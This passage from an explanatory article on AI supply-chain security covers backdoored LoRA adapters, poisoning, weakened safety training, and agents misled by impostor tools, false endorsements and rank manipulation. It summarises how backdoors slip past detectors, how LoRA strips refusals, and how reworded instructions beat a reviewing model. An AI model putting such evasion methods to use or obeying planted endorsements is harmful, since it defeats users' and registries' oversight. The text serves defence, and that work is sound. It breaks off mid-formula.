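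Hugging Face's replacement format, safetensors, has a short header listing the name, shape and position of each matrix, followed by the raw numbers. The format has no place for executable code. The security company Trail of Bits audited it in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file execute code. PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, has also restricted by default what a pickle file can do since version 2.6, released in January 2025.

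Dana should insist on safetensors from every publisher, since the format removes a class of attack and has almost no downside. She would still need to refuse any separate Python code that came with the model. A safetensors file can also contain a backdoor in the weights, because the format guarantees only how the numbers are stored, not what a model does with them.

### A few dozen poisoned examples

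Surprisingly little data can put a backdoor into an adapter. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 to recognise prompt injections (text written to hijack a language model). Lelle added varying numbers of poisoned examples to a clean training set of 546. Each poisoned example contained a reference to a particular internet standard, followed by a hijacking message, and was labelled "benign".

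Ten poisoned examples had almost no effect. With 19, the trigger got hijacking messages past the classifier 56% of the time on average. With 23, about 4.2% of the size of the honest set, it did so 92% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary messages stayed at around 95% throughout, so a buyer who ran the usual tests would have seen nothing wrong. The larger 7-billion-parameter version of the model learned the backdoor from fewer examples, reaching 58% success with five.

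Phrases similar to the exact trigger also activated the backdoor. After training with 50 poisoned examples, the adapter let through 96% of hijacking messages that cited other standards from the same series, but only 17% of those that cited similar documents from other bodies. It had evidently learned the series' abbreviation, RFC, rather than the general idea of a technical citation. On a small Llama model, the adapter responded to almost any opening that began with the word "per". An attacker can therefore vary the phrase, but an honest user may trigger the backdoor by accident, and a tester can find it without guessing the exact phrase.

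Image models are vulnerable too. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a trigger such as "cool car" produces a picture of something else while "car" still produces a car. Ordinary training on poisoned data succeeded only about 5% of the time, because the two phrases mean nearly the same thing to the model. A method designed to separate them raised the success rate to 99.8%.

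Researchers made all of these backdoors, and I know of no confirmed case of a criminal spreading one through a public adapter. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several published attacks under the same conditions. Attacks that edit weights directly had lost much of their effect on newer models, and backdoors meant to carry over from one language to another failed completely on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. But the lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because the victim of a working backdoor may not know about it.

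### One backdoor in many adapters

A backdoor in an invoice-sorting adapter might reach only a few dozen users, but the LoRATK study showed how to scale the attack up. Corrections to a matrix can be added together, as in W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, so an attacker can train one backdoor and combine it with many useful adapters that other people have published. The attacker can then upload each combination as a new adapter without further training.

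The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. The model averaged about 70% on eight tests of commonsense reasoning without an adapter and 87.5% with clean adapters. The poisoned combinations still scored about 85%, and their backdoors worked about 96% of the time. On Mistral-7B, the backdoor worked less often with the same two methods, at 73% and 83% in one set of reasoning tests. Scores on a coding test fell from about 44% with a clean adapter to 34–35% with a poisoned one, a drop that a careful user would probably notice.

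For Dana, such an adapter resembles the "improved" skills in the TrojanPony campaign. The useful part is somebody else's honest work and performs as advertised, so she can't learn much about the publisher from good reviews or a good benchmark score. However, because every mass-produced copy contains the same added component, a registry might be able to recognise it by comparing adapters with one another, at least until attackers began training a new backdoor for each batch.

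Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, removed another obstacle, the need for the original training data. Publishers often keep that data to themselves. The researchers had a language model write new examples of the adapter's task, used these to train a poisoned version, and blended it with the original so that the parts most important to the task changed least. They then tested the results with two existing detectors, PEFTGuard and LLMScan:

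| Adapter's task | Trigger | Attack success | False triggers | Caught by PEFTGuard | Caught by LLMScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether content is safe | A fixed sentence | 82% | 7% | 0% | 72% |
| Masking personal data | A fixed sentence | 77% | 18% | 0% | 89% |
| General chat | A topic | 78% | 35% | 0% | 22% |
| Medical questions | A topic | 67% | 34% | 0% | 25% |

In the test, the last two adapters produced the attacker's chosen behaviour on about a third of inputs without the trigger. These false triggers make them less stealthy than the detectors' results suggest. Users would complain about a medical chatbot that kept recommending the same brand of medicine. The safety judge is more worrying, because it rarely had false triggers and scored slightly higher on its normal task than the original did.

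### Can a scan find a backdoor?

PEFTGuard's 0% on the new attack is surprising because *PEFTGuard* (2024) reported between 98% and 100% accuracy on adapters for Llama-2-7B. The tool learns to recognise poisoned weights from examples, and the new attack produced weights unlike those examples. Much of the research on detection follows this pattern, in which detectors score almost perfectly on one set of backdoors and miss many in the next.

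*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general sign of a backdoor, which is that an adapter's changes are concentrated in a few strong directions. A backdoor tends to have this effect because it is a simple rule. The detector measures the concentration with 20 statistics, without running the model. It correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters in each of three model families.

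The result is impressive, but the conditions favoured the detector. It needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters from each family for training, and the test used the same two kinds of trigger as the training data. In the main experiments, the researchers changed only one layer of each model, whereas adapters in real use commonly change many. They also assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

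Zero false alarms among 50 clean adapters is also consistent with a fairly high false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 5.8% of clean adapters would still flag none in a sample of 50 about one time in twenty. On a registry of 100,000 adapters, of which 0.5% were poisoned, that detector would raise about 5,800 false alarms. Even if it caught all 500 poisoned adapters, only about 8% of its warnings would be correct.

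Lelle's own results show that such a method can perform much worse on a different model. One simple statistic separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the 7-billion-parameter version, a poisoned adapter had only a 65% chance of scoring higher than a clean one, compared with 50% for guessing.

Testing behaviour carried over better. Lelle put 21 phrases in front of known hijacking messages and checked whether any of them changed the adapter's answer. When the phrases included any reference to the same series of standards, the test caught all 30 poisoned adapters. Without such a reference it caught 25 or 26, depending on the statistic, and the ones it missed all had unreliable backdoors. It raised no false alarms, but this is weak evidence because there were only four clean adapters and Lelle set the threshold just high enough to pass them. The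 test also requires knowing what a wrong answer looks like, which is easy for a classifier but much harder for an adapter that gives advice or writes code.

Microsoft's scanner, announced in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), doesn't require anyone to guess the trigger. Models tend to memorise some of their training data, so the scanner gets the model to produce memorised text. It then picks out recurring fragments and ranks them by how strongly they disturb the model's attention and output. The Hacker News reports that the scanner doesn't work on proprietary models, which matters little for adapters because their weights are public.

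According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Vaguer triggers are harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about fictional franchises. One of the 512 texts the model produced was related to the backdoor.

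For image adapters, *TokenScanner* (2026) instead tries every entry in the model's vocabulary. It raised no false alarms on 120 clean adapters for each type of attack. This is a better test than most because the researchers had trained the clean adapters with the same settings as the poisoned ones.

An attacker who knows about a scan may be able to train a backdoor that evades it. Khilar (2026) tested this in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* by attacking the paper's own method, which compares a suspect model with its base and with a few clean fine-tunes, and picks out the word that the changes favour most. The method correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, on two models with fewer than 400 million parameters. Khilar then trained eight more backdoored models with a penalty for anything the method would detect. The method failed on all eight,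 while the backdoors worked every time and the models' normal accuracy didn't change. These were full fine-tunes, not adapters, but there is no obvious reason why an adapter's publisher couldn't do the same.

Theoretical results support the same conclusion, at least for the most capable attackers. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who constructs certain simple neural networks can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. Those proofs cover attackers who design the weights directly. It is disputed whether they extend to attackers who only train on poisoned examples, and Khilar cites an argument that they don't.

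IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, spent several years studying how to find and remove backdoors in models. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that scanning a model's weights is fast but works much less well on large models. Searching for the backdoor's trigger worked better as models grew, but took much more computing. Removing a known backdoor without damaging the model remains unsolved, and a cleaned model may keep part of the backdoor.

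A scan is still worth running because it costs little compared with a loss and will catch an attacker who is careless or doesn't know about the scan. But a pass should change Dana's estimate much less than the published accuracy figures suggest.

### Harm from an honest publisher

Trusting the publisher is not enough, because a publisher can make a model less safe without meaning to. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, even if every example in the new data is harmless.

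In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a popular collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The model gave harmful answers to 0.3% of 330 dangerous requests before the fine-tuning and 16.1% afterwards. This is probably because the new data rewards the model for doing whatever the user asks and contains almost no refusals.

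The choice of harmless training data can greatly affect how often a model complies with harmful requests. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What Is in Your Safe Data?*, picked 100 innocent-looking examples that most resembled harmful ones in their effect on the model. After training on these, the same Llama model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after training on 100 random examples. Lists and mathematics questions were common among the picked examples, so a publisher who read the data carefully would have had no reason to remove them.

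Published models have the same problem. In 2024 the security company Robust Intelligence tested versions of Llama-2-7B that Microsoft researchers had adapted for medicine, finance and law. It reported that the adapted versions were more than 22 times as likely as the original to produce a harmful response. Nobody doubts who made those models or suspects the researchers of malice. In 2026 tests for their survey, Li, Liu and colleagues again found that fine-tuning on entirely benign examples can compromise the safety training of chat models. They also found that the amount of damage and the success of any defence depend heavily on the model.

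Most of this work retrained whole models, but an adapter can also remove safety training, even though it changes far fewer parameters. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to do this deliberately to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat. They spent less than $200, and the resulting model refused only about 1% of harmful requests.

These studies measured refusals of harmful requests from the user, which Dana isn't going to make to an invoice sorter. They don't directly show that a fine-tuned model is easier for an outsider to hijack, for example through the text of an invoice. Testing for that would be more important for an agent that handles strangers' documents. A competent publisher could test both refusals and resistance to hijacking before and after fine-tuning, then publish the results. Dana would learn more from those results than from another year of the publisher's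 good reputation.

An honest publisher can also pass on someone else's backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models had trained on far more clean data. If paperclerk trained the invoice adapter on a public dataset that anyone can contribute to, the attacker might have added poisoned documents to it.

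A model can acquire a trigger that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" Trojans, in which a model learns a false shortcut from its data, such as linking cows with grass, and an attacker can later exploit it. Checking the publisher's background won't reveal these triggers.

### Where did this model come from?

An adapter is useless without its base model, so its origin includes that model's origin too. Publishers state the base model in a model card, a document that describes how a model was made and what it is for. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed the idea, and Hugging Face uses a field in the card to draw a family tree for each model. The publisher fills in that field, and nothing requires the entry to be true or the card to be complete. *What's Documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) examined 32,111 cards and found that publishers filled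 in the training section most consistently. The sections on limitations and evaluation, which Dana would need to judge competence, were among the most neglected.

A signature can at least establish who published the model card and files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025, with contributors including Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes and signs the list, either through Sigstore or with the publisher's own key.

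NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Elsewhere, uptake probably depends on whether registries require signatures. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which predates OpenSSF's tool, found that signatures were rare on Hugging Face, where they are optional, and nearly universal on Maven Central, a Java software registry that requires them.

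Even a signed record of how a model was trained is harder to verify than a record of how a program was built. An outsider can rebuild many programs from source and get an identical file. Training usually involves small random variations in the hardware's arithmetic, so an honest repeat with the same data and settings will normally give slightly different weights. The hashes then won't match, and the difference could hide a backdoor. Dana's employer could pay someone to retrain a small adapter from the published data and use the new copy, but it would then have little need for paperclerk's file.

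Statistical tests can check a claim about ancestry without relying on the publisher. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), by a team at Stanford, describes tests that use the order of the units inside a neural network's layers. This order is arbitrary, because shuffling the units in a layer along with their connections leaves the model's answers unchanged. A model descended from another usually keeps the same order, so unit 17 in one resembles unit 17 in the other. There is no reason to expect this resemblance if the two models began training separately.

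The test measures how similar the two models are unit by unit, then repeatedly shuffles one model's units and measures again. If the models were unrelated, the original order would give a higher similarity than all of 999 random shuffles only once in 1,000 tries. The team applied this test to all 210 pairs among 21 public models and correctly identified every related pair. A publisher could hide a model's ancestry from this test by shuffling its units before release, so the researchers developed a second test that first matches up corresponding units. The second test doesn't give exact probabilities but is much harder to evade.

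If the weights are secret, a tester can compare the models' answers instead. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, check whether a suspect model agrees with its supposed parent more often than unrelated models do. In tests on more than 600 models, they found 80–90% of all descendants, and 90–95% of the models they flagged as descendants were correctly identified.

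When their error rates are unknown, such comparisons mostly lead to disputes. In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and accused Huawei of copying. Huawei denied it. How strongly the correlation supports the accusation depends on how often unrelated models of similar design score as high.

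If researchers discover a backdoor in a popular base model, Dana could use a lineage test to check whether the model on her laptop inherited the base model's weights. The test can't show whether paperclerk's 131,072 numbers per matrix are harmless.

### Does the country matter?

Some governments judge models by a broader kind of origin, the developer's country. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Australia and Texas banned the company's products from government devices, and Italy's privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. A main concern was that DeepSeek's app sends users' data to servers in China. That is a sound reason to keep the app off official phones, but it doesn't apply to R1's weights when someone runs them on their own computer without an internet connection.

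Evaluations of the models themselves give more specific reasons for caution. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to follow a hijacker's instructions as those built on the American models. CAISI belongs to a government competing with China, so independent replication would be welcome, but the gaps are too large to dismiss.

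These are failures of competence or priorities, not evidence of sabotage, and they resemble what harmless fine-tuning does to a Western model. The closest thing to a political trigger comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which in November 2025 asked R1 to write code for various imaginary customers. About 19% of the programs had serious security flaws in ordinary cases, compared with 27% when the customer was an industrial site in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules than a deliberate backdoor, though the flaws would be equally dangerous to someone running the code.

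The label also becomes unclear once people modify a model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese original avoided. Most of that version's training took place in China, and a developer in a third country could now add an adapter to it. A ban on models published by Chinese companies would miss Perplexity's version, while a ban on models derived from Chinese ones would cover it even though Perplexity had tried to fix it. CAISI's tests can be run on the original and on any modified version.

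## How do agents weigh origin when they choose?

So far Dana has chosen her own components, but if her agent has permission to search marketplaces and install what it finds, it can choose for her. If she asks it to complete a tax form, it may install pdf-forms on her laptop before she has heard of paperclerk.

The agent first turns her request into search terms, and a marketplace returns a ranked list of skills. The model reads the names and descriptions on that list and picks one, which the agent then installs and loads. Evidence of origin could help at each step, but it usually plays little or no part:

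| Step | What usually decides it now | How origin could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Search | How well the skill's text matches the request | Search only approved publishers |
| Ranking | Text match and, on some sites, downloads | Rank publishers with a checked identity higher |
| Choice | The publisher's own name and description for the skill | Show an identity that the marketplace has checked |
| Loading | Nothing further | Compare the publisher's key and the files' hash with stored ones |

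*Skill-Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does all of this across four marketplaces. Given a request for a script that charts sales from an Excel file, it identified seven requirements, found 24 candidate skills and recommended three. The paper states that the procedure "does not consider security at any step". It also says that a marketplace's record doesn't show who published a skill. That is too strong for ClawHub, whose Skill Cards name the publisher, though Skill-Composer wouldn't use that information.

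Some of the system's rules could favour an impostor. When two candidates have the same description, it treats them as duplicates and keeps the more complete one, so a copy of pdf-forms with an extra file could replace the original.

Other systems don't seem to do much better. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) sorts selection methods into four groups, based on the current situation, combinations of skills, cost and usefulness, and feedback. None is based on the publisher. Marketplaces also give agents little help in judging origin. According to *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), SkillHub scores skills on six qualities and SkillNet on five, but neither list includes who made the skill, and SkillsMP provides no evaluation data.

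People seem to favour known publishers. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) found that servers marked as official on MCP lists accounted for about 5% of 177,000 tools but 45 million of 78 million downloads. But official servers also tend to connect to popular services, so this doesn't prove that users were looking for a trustworthy source.

### Can a publisher buy a better ranking with words?

Many marketplaces rank skills with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) tested how easily a publisher can exploit this ranking. They took 100 skills from ClawHub, 20 in each of five categories, and added about 20 tokens to the end of each SKILL.md. An automated search chose these tokens to match a query such as "travel". They look like a string of loosely related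 terms to a person.

With an OpenAI embedding model, the altered skill scored higher than its original in 86% of cases. It ranked in the top ten in its category 80% of the time and in the top three 56% of the time. The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the altered skill competed with only 20 others and would make the top ten about half the time by chance. It would make the top three by chance only about one time in seven.

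Download counts offered some protection, but not much. Saha and colleagues also used a formula modelled on ClawHub's:

score = word match + similarity of meaning + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

The formula has no term for the publisher. If its logarithm is natural, ten times as many downloads adds only about 0.18 to the result. Altered skills with an average number of downloads still won 74% of comparisons.

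### Praise and false endorsements

Once a skill is on the list, its description can influence the model directly. In a second experiment, Saha and colleagues gave an agent two versions of the same skill. One had an extra sentence in its description, such as a claim that it was the best skill for the job or that cybersecurity teams trusted it. They ran 2,000 trials on each of four models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 235B. On average, the agents picked the version with the extra sentence 77.6% of the time. Boasts and instructions to choose the skill worked best, but claims of trustworthiness also helped.

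The sentence may not explain the whole effect. In the paper's examples, the altered skill also has "-pro" added to its name, and in one it comes first on the list. List order can matter a great deal. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) showed two small OpenAI models pairs of tools in both orders. When the listings were identical, both models picked the first tool about 86% of the time. In an earlier exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the second tool more often.

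With order balanced out, praise still had a large effect. Combining four kinds of praise raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini. A claim of popularity alone added 18 and 16 points. Praise also led to wrong choices. When one tool's numeric limit was too small for the task, GPT-5.4-nano picked it 16% of the time without praise and 51% with it. Even with praise, neither model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language. Wang calls the results provisional until independent raters finish judging the phrases.

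Badhe, Chung and Tiwari (2026), in *Agent Skill Security*, tested false endorsements with 177 real skills, part of a collection of 327 from SkillsMP. Their test, SkillSec-Eval, gave Gemini 3.5 Flash a shortlist of up to five skills, one of them malicious, and showed it only names, descriptions and requested permissions. The malicious skill's chances depended heavily on its description:

| Malicious skill's description | Times chosen | Share |
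|---|---|---|
| Invented ratings, badges or endorsements | 68 of 149 | 45.6% |
| Copied from an honest skill | 16 of 162 | 9.9% |
| Orders telling the model to choose it | 9 of 192 | 4.7% |

Orders mostly didn't change the model's choices, but endorsements easily did. By contrast, in the experiment by Saha and colleagues, instructions to choose a skill were among the most effective additions. The two experiments used different models and wording, so it's unclear which result is typical.

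When a language model first rewrote the descriptions as neutral text, the success rate of false endorsements fell to 8.7%. This defence is useful, but it also removes true endorsements, because the description alone doesn't show which endorsements are true.

### Claims of official status

Someone can also present a tool as coming from a trusted provider. An agent may be connected to several MCP servers at once, and the protocol requires tool names to be unique only within each server. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) set up a legitimate server with a tool for fetching datasets and an impostor server with a competing tool. They tried 12 versions of the impostor's listing on five models, with 50 trials of each.

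The table gives the results for four versions, all of which accepted the same inputs as the honest tool. The first number is how often the model used the impostor's tool, and the number in brackets is how often it asked the user instead:

| Model | Different name, copied description | Different name, claim of official or approved status | Same name, copied description | Same name, claim of official or approved status |
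|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% (0%) | 4% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 96% (0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% (0%) | 0% (22%) | 6% (94%) | 26% (74%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% (0%) | 42% (56%) | 84% (16%) | 70% (30%) |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0% (0%) | 20% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 22% (0%) | 50% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

The first two columns give the clearest evidence about origin. The impostor's description made the same offer in both, but in the second it also described the impostor as approved, verified or secure, although nobody had approved it. With that addition, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the impostor in 42% of trials.

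In the third column, the two listings had the same name, description and inputs, so the model had no good way to tell them apart. Three models used the impostor every time, even though half of the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. The 100% rates may partly reflect list order, since Anbiaee and colleagues don't describe swapping it. Claude Sonnet 5 usually asked, which is safer, but Dana would then have to choose between two listings that look the same to her too.

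Models can also prefer one honest provider to another for poor reasons. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave seven models groups of five interchangeable web services to choose from, and all seven models showed strong preferences. Changing a service's description generally shifted the choices more than changing its name. Extra training on text about one provider's service raised that service's share of a small Qwen model's choices from 0.6% to 12.8%. A model may therefore favour a provider because its training data mentioned that provider often, which is weak evidence that the provider is safe.

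### Package names that don't exist

A coding agent may skip the search and install a package whose name the model has made up. The installation normally fails, unless an attacker has already registered the name, a trick known as slopsquatting.

Spracklen and colleagues made the original measurement on 576,000 code samples from 16 models released by mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live npm and PyPI registries in November. The models' rates of nonexistent packages ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%, and the one open model, from DeepSeek, had a rate of 4.8%.

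Between 2.2% and 3.4% of responses contained at least one invented name. If Dana's employer had an agent write 1,000 programs of the same kind, about 22 to 34 would call for something that doesn't exist. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of those could reach users of several companies' models. The registries block some of the names, but not all.

Few attackers seem to have exploited these invented names so far. Of 2,282 names, people registered 25 within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, while some of the others may be harmless or belong to researchers. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

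Churilov didn't test agents that can look a package up before installing it. Such an agent would notice that a name doesn't exist, but once an attacker has registered the name, the same lookup would seem to confirm it. The package's creation date is a better clue, because a package created after the model's training data ended can't be the one the model learned about.

### Should the model or the software decide?

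The argument for keeping the decision outside the model is that a model reads claims of origin as text, and anyone can write "officially verified" in a description. A program that verifies signatures checks the files against the key it has stored for paperclerk and refuses the skill if the check fails, regardless of what an impostor writes in SKILL.md.

The program can also run before the model sees the list, so that a skill from an unapproved publisher can't influence the model. Anbiaee and colleagues recommend this kind of enforcement, with signed tool descriptions and identifiers tied to a provider.

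Labeling an advertised tool deters models from choosing it more reliably than a general warning does. When Wang warned five models that some tools came from commercial partners, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 became clearly less likely to choose the advertised one. A "Sponsored" label on the tool itself reduced its share of selections by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of the five models. A dishonest publisher won't add that label voluntarily, so the marketplace would have to.

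The model can still judge which skills suit the task. Blankenstein and colleagues had a small model list every tool that could handle a request, and software then picked one at random. Over 99% of the tools on those lists were suitable. The researchers designed this method to treat providers fairly, but the software could instead pick the suitable tool with the best evidence of origin.

The main objection is that a capable agent can examine more than a signature check does. Before installing pdf-forms, an agent could take a few minutes to read every file, look through the repository's history and compare the script with its description. A program that only checks keys can't do this, and Dana wouldn't take the time on a busy afternoon.

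There is some evidence that an agent that investigates a publisher chooses better than a hurried user. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit that exposed ClawHub's first malware campaign. Most of the selection experiments also understate what agents can do, because they had the model choose from short listings without time or tools to look into the publisher. But none of these studies compares the two, so the claim is plausible but untested.

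Models that review whole skills can also be fooled. Saha and colleagues built a copy of ClawHub's scanning process, which includes a language model, and tested it on 94 skills with a harmful instruction added. It marked none as clean, but it marked about 32% as only "suspicious", which wouldn't block a download. When the researchers reworded the instructions to sound like routine office work, 74% were not blocked. Adding text that told the reviewing model to approve the skill did little to prevent blocking. The worst failure came from the surrounding software, which passed only the first 10,000 characters of SKILL.md to the model, so harmful instructions placed later in the file were never blocked.

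An investigating agent also has to rely on pages that the attacker may have written. The audit that wrongly described AIR Security's imitation website as the vendor's own relied on such a page.

In SkillSec-Eval's test of marketplace admission, fixed rules and a language model's review kept out more malicious skills together than either did alone. Badhe and colleagues submitted 35 malicious skills and 10 honest ones. The rules, which included signature and hash checks, let in 52.9% of the malicious skills, the model let in 42.9%, and the two together let in 7.9%. The model also rejected two of the honest skills. The test was small, and the exact figures are doubtful because neither 52.9% nor 7.9% of 35 is a whole number. But it makes sense that the combination did better, because the rules missed harmful instructions in properly signed files, while the model missed bad signatures and old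 versions.

This favours letting the model reject a skill but not overrule a failed check. If the signature on pdf-forms doesn't match paperclerk's stored key, the software should refuse to install the skill, however convincing its description is. If the signature matches, the model can still read the files and reject the skill.

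## What should the default be?

Software that can refuse a component needs a rule for the ones nobody has examined yet. The three ways of establishing trust have different weaknesses:

| | Trust on first use | Central authority | Web of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users must trust at the start | The first key or copy they receive | The authority and everyone it allows to approve things | The people they rate, and those people's judgment of others |
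| What one failure exposes | Anyone whose first contact is with an attacker, or all existing users if the publisher turns malicious | Potentially everyone who relies on the authority | Everyone whose chain of vouching includes the fooled member |
| How soon someone notices | At the next genuine contact, or perhaps never if the publisher was malicious from the start | From hours (LiteLLM) to a median of 282 days (malware in the Chrome Web Store) | Largely by luck, about a month after release in the case of xz |
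| How users withdraw trust | Each user deletes the stored key or the component | The authority revokes its approval for everyone, but installed copies often remain | Each member withdraws their own vouch |
| What newcomers pay | Nothing | A fee, an identity check or a wait | Time spent earning other members' trust |

The methods work better together. A marketplace can identify paperclerk at first contact, Dana's software can store the key for later checks, and an outside auditor can vouch for a particular version of pdf-forms. But most components arrive with little of this evidence, so the software still needs a default.

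### Four candidates

The easiest default is to trust known publishers, which works well as long as attackers rarely control established names. An attacker who takes over a name also gains the trust users place in it. According to Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm*, an attacker hijacked a code-generation tool in August, and the tool then stole cloud credentials and republished itself on three registries.

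A stricter default is to trust nothing until someone has examined it. This protects against stolen accounts and is fair to unknown developers, because it ignores who published the component. npm now applies a narrow version of this default. According to Trent (2026), in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*, version 12 of npm's command-line tool, released in July, skips a package's installation scripts unless the developer installing the package has approved it. That is practical because most packages don't need such scripts. Examining everything a component does costs far more. At $40 a check, examining 200 components would cost Dana's employer $8,000, not counting updates.

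With an approved list, a competent person examines each component once and software blocks everything else, so a persuasive description can't sway the agent. Curated skills may also work better. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which curated skills raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3. The comparison left out skills written by strangers, so it supports curation only indirectly. The larger problem is that someone has to maintain the list, and a small bookkeeping firm has nobody to do it.

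The last option is to use a component's origin to decide how much checking it needs and how much access it gets. Under the expected-loss rule, the most Dana should risk on an unexamined component is its value divided by the chance that it is malicious. For a skill worth $100, that is about $160,000 if the chance is 0.063%, $16,000 at 0.62% and $5,300 at 1.9%, the rate Snyk found in its ClawHub sample. Dana can only estimate that chance, but her software can limit the possible loss. She can then use components from unknown publishers under a lower limit instead of refusing them. This seems the best of the four options, provided the software enforces the limits.

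### Permissions and sandboxes

Enforcement starts with a list of what the component needs. For pdf-forms, the list might be "read and write one folder, no network". Dana or her employer accepts or rejects the list, and the runtime blocks anything outside it. The skills standard leaves out the blocking step. Li and colleagues describe a December 2025 demonstration in which a skill ran real ransomware after a single approval gave it lasting permission to read and write files, download code and open network connections.

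A sandbox can enforce the list. Dana's runtime could copy one blank form into a container, let the skill fill it in, and copy the result back. Ransomware in that container could encrypt only that form. But the list is still necessary because, as Li and colleagues point out, neither the user nor an auditing tool can tell whether a sandbox is adequate if the skill's needs aren't stated.

The limits also have to cover the agent, because instructions in SKILL.md could otherwise lead it to send the form to a stranger using the agent's own email tool. A model reads all its loaded skills in one context, so the runtime can't reliably tell which skill prompted an action. The safest rule is to apply the strictest skill's limits to the whole session. But Dana would then have to start a new session to email the finished form to a client.

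Permissions must be narrow to be useful. A general permission to send email would have allowed the hidden copies that postmark-mcp sent, but one limited to addresses Dana had chosen would have blocked them, if the runtime could inspect each message.

Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, checks a skill before installation. It infers from the files what the skill could do, rates that access as none, read, write or admin, and reports anything beyond what the skill's declaration lists. In Bhardwaj's test it caught 250 of 270 malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 270 benign ones. However, a program generated the test skills, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that real benign skills would be a harder test because they often run other programs and use the network. The tool also misses commands that a script assembles only while running, though a sandbox could still block their effects.

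### Promotion and demotion

Instead of setting limits for each component separately, a company could sort them into tiers. This is one possible arrangement:

| Tier | How a component gets there | Access | What happens to an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Unknown publisher, but an automatic scan found nothing serious | A copy of the files for one task, no network | The software scans it again |
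| Known | The publisher has a stored key and a good record, or a trusted auditor has approved the component | Named folders and web addresses | It waits a week, and any new permission needs approval |
| Reviewed | Someone has read this exact version | Whatever the review covered, possibly including passwords or payments | It runs as "known" until someone reviews the changes |

Promotion shouldn't depend on age or downloads alone, because patient attackers can acquire both, as the cloned skills on skills.sh and the xz backdoor showed.

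Demotion should be automatic and immediate when, for example, a component's key changes, it gets a new owner or an auditor withdraws approval. False alarms will happen, but they do less harm than the web's key pins did when they locked readers out of a site, because a demoted component can keep running with less access.

### Can a formula set the tier?

SkillFortify also calculates a trust score, which could assign tiers automatically. It rates four kinds of evidence from 0 to 1: provenance (P), behaviour as judged by its own scan (B), community use and reviews (C), and the skill's history of security problems (H). By default, the score is

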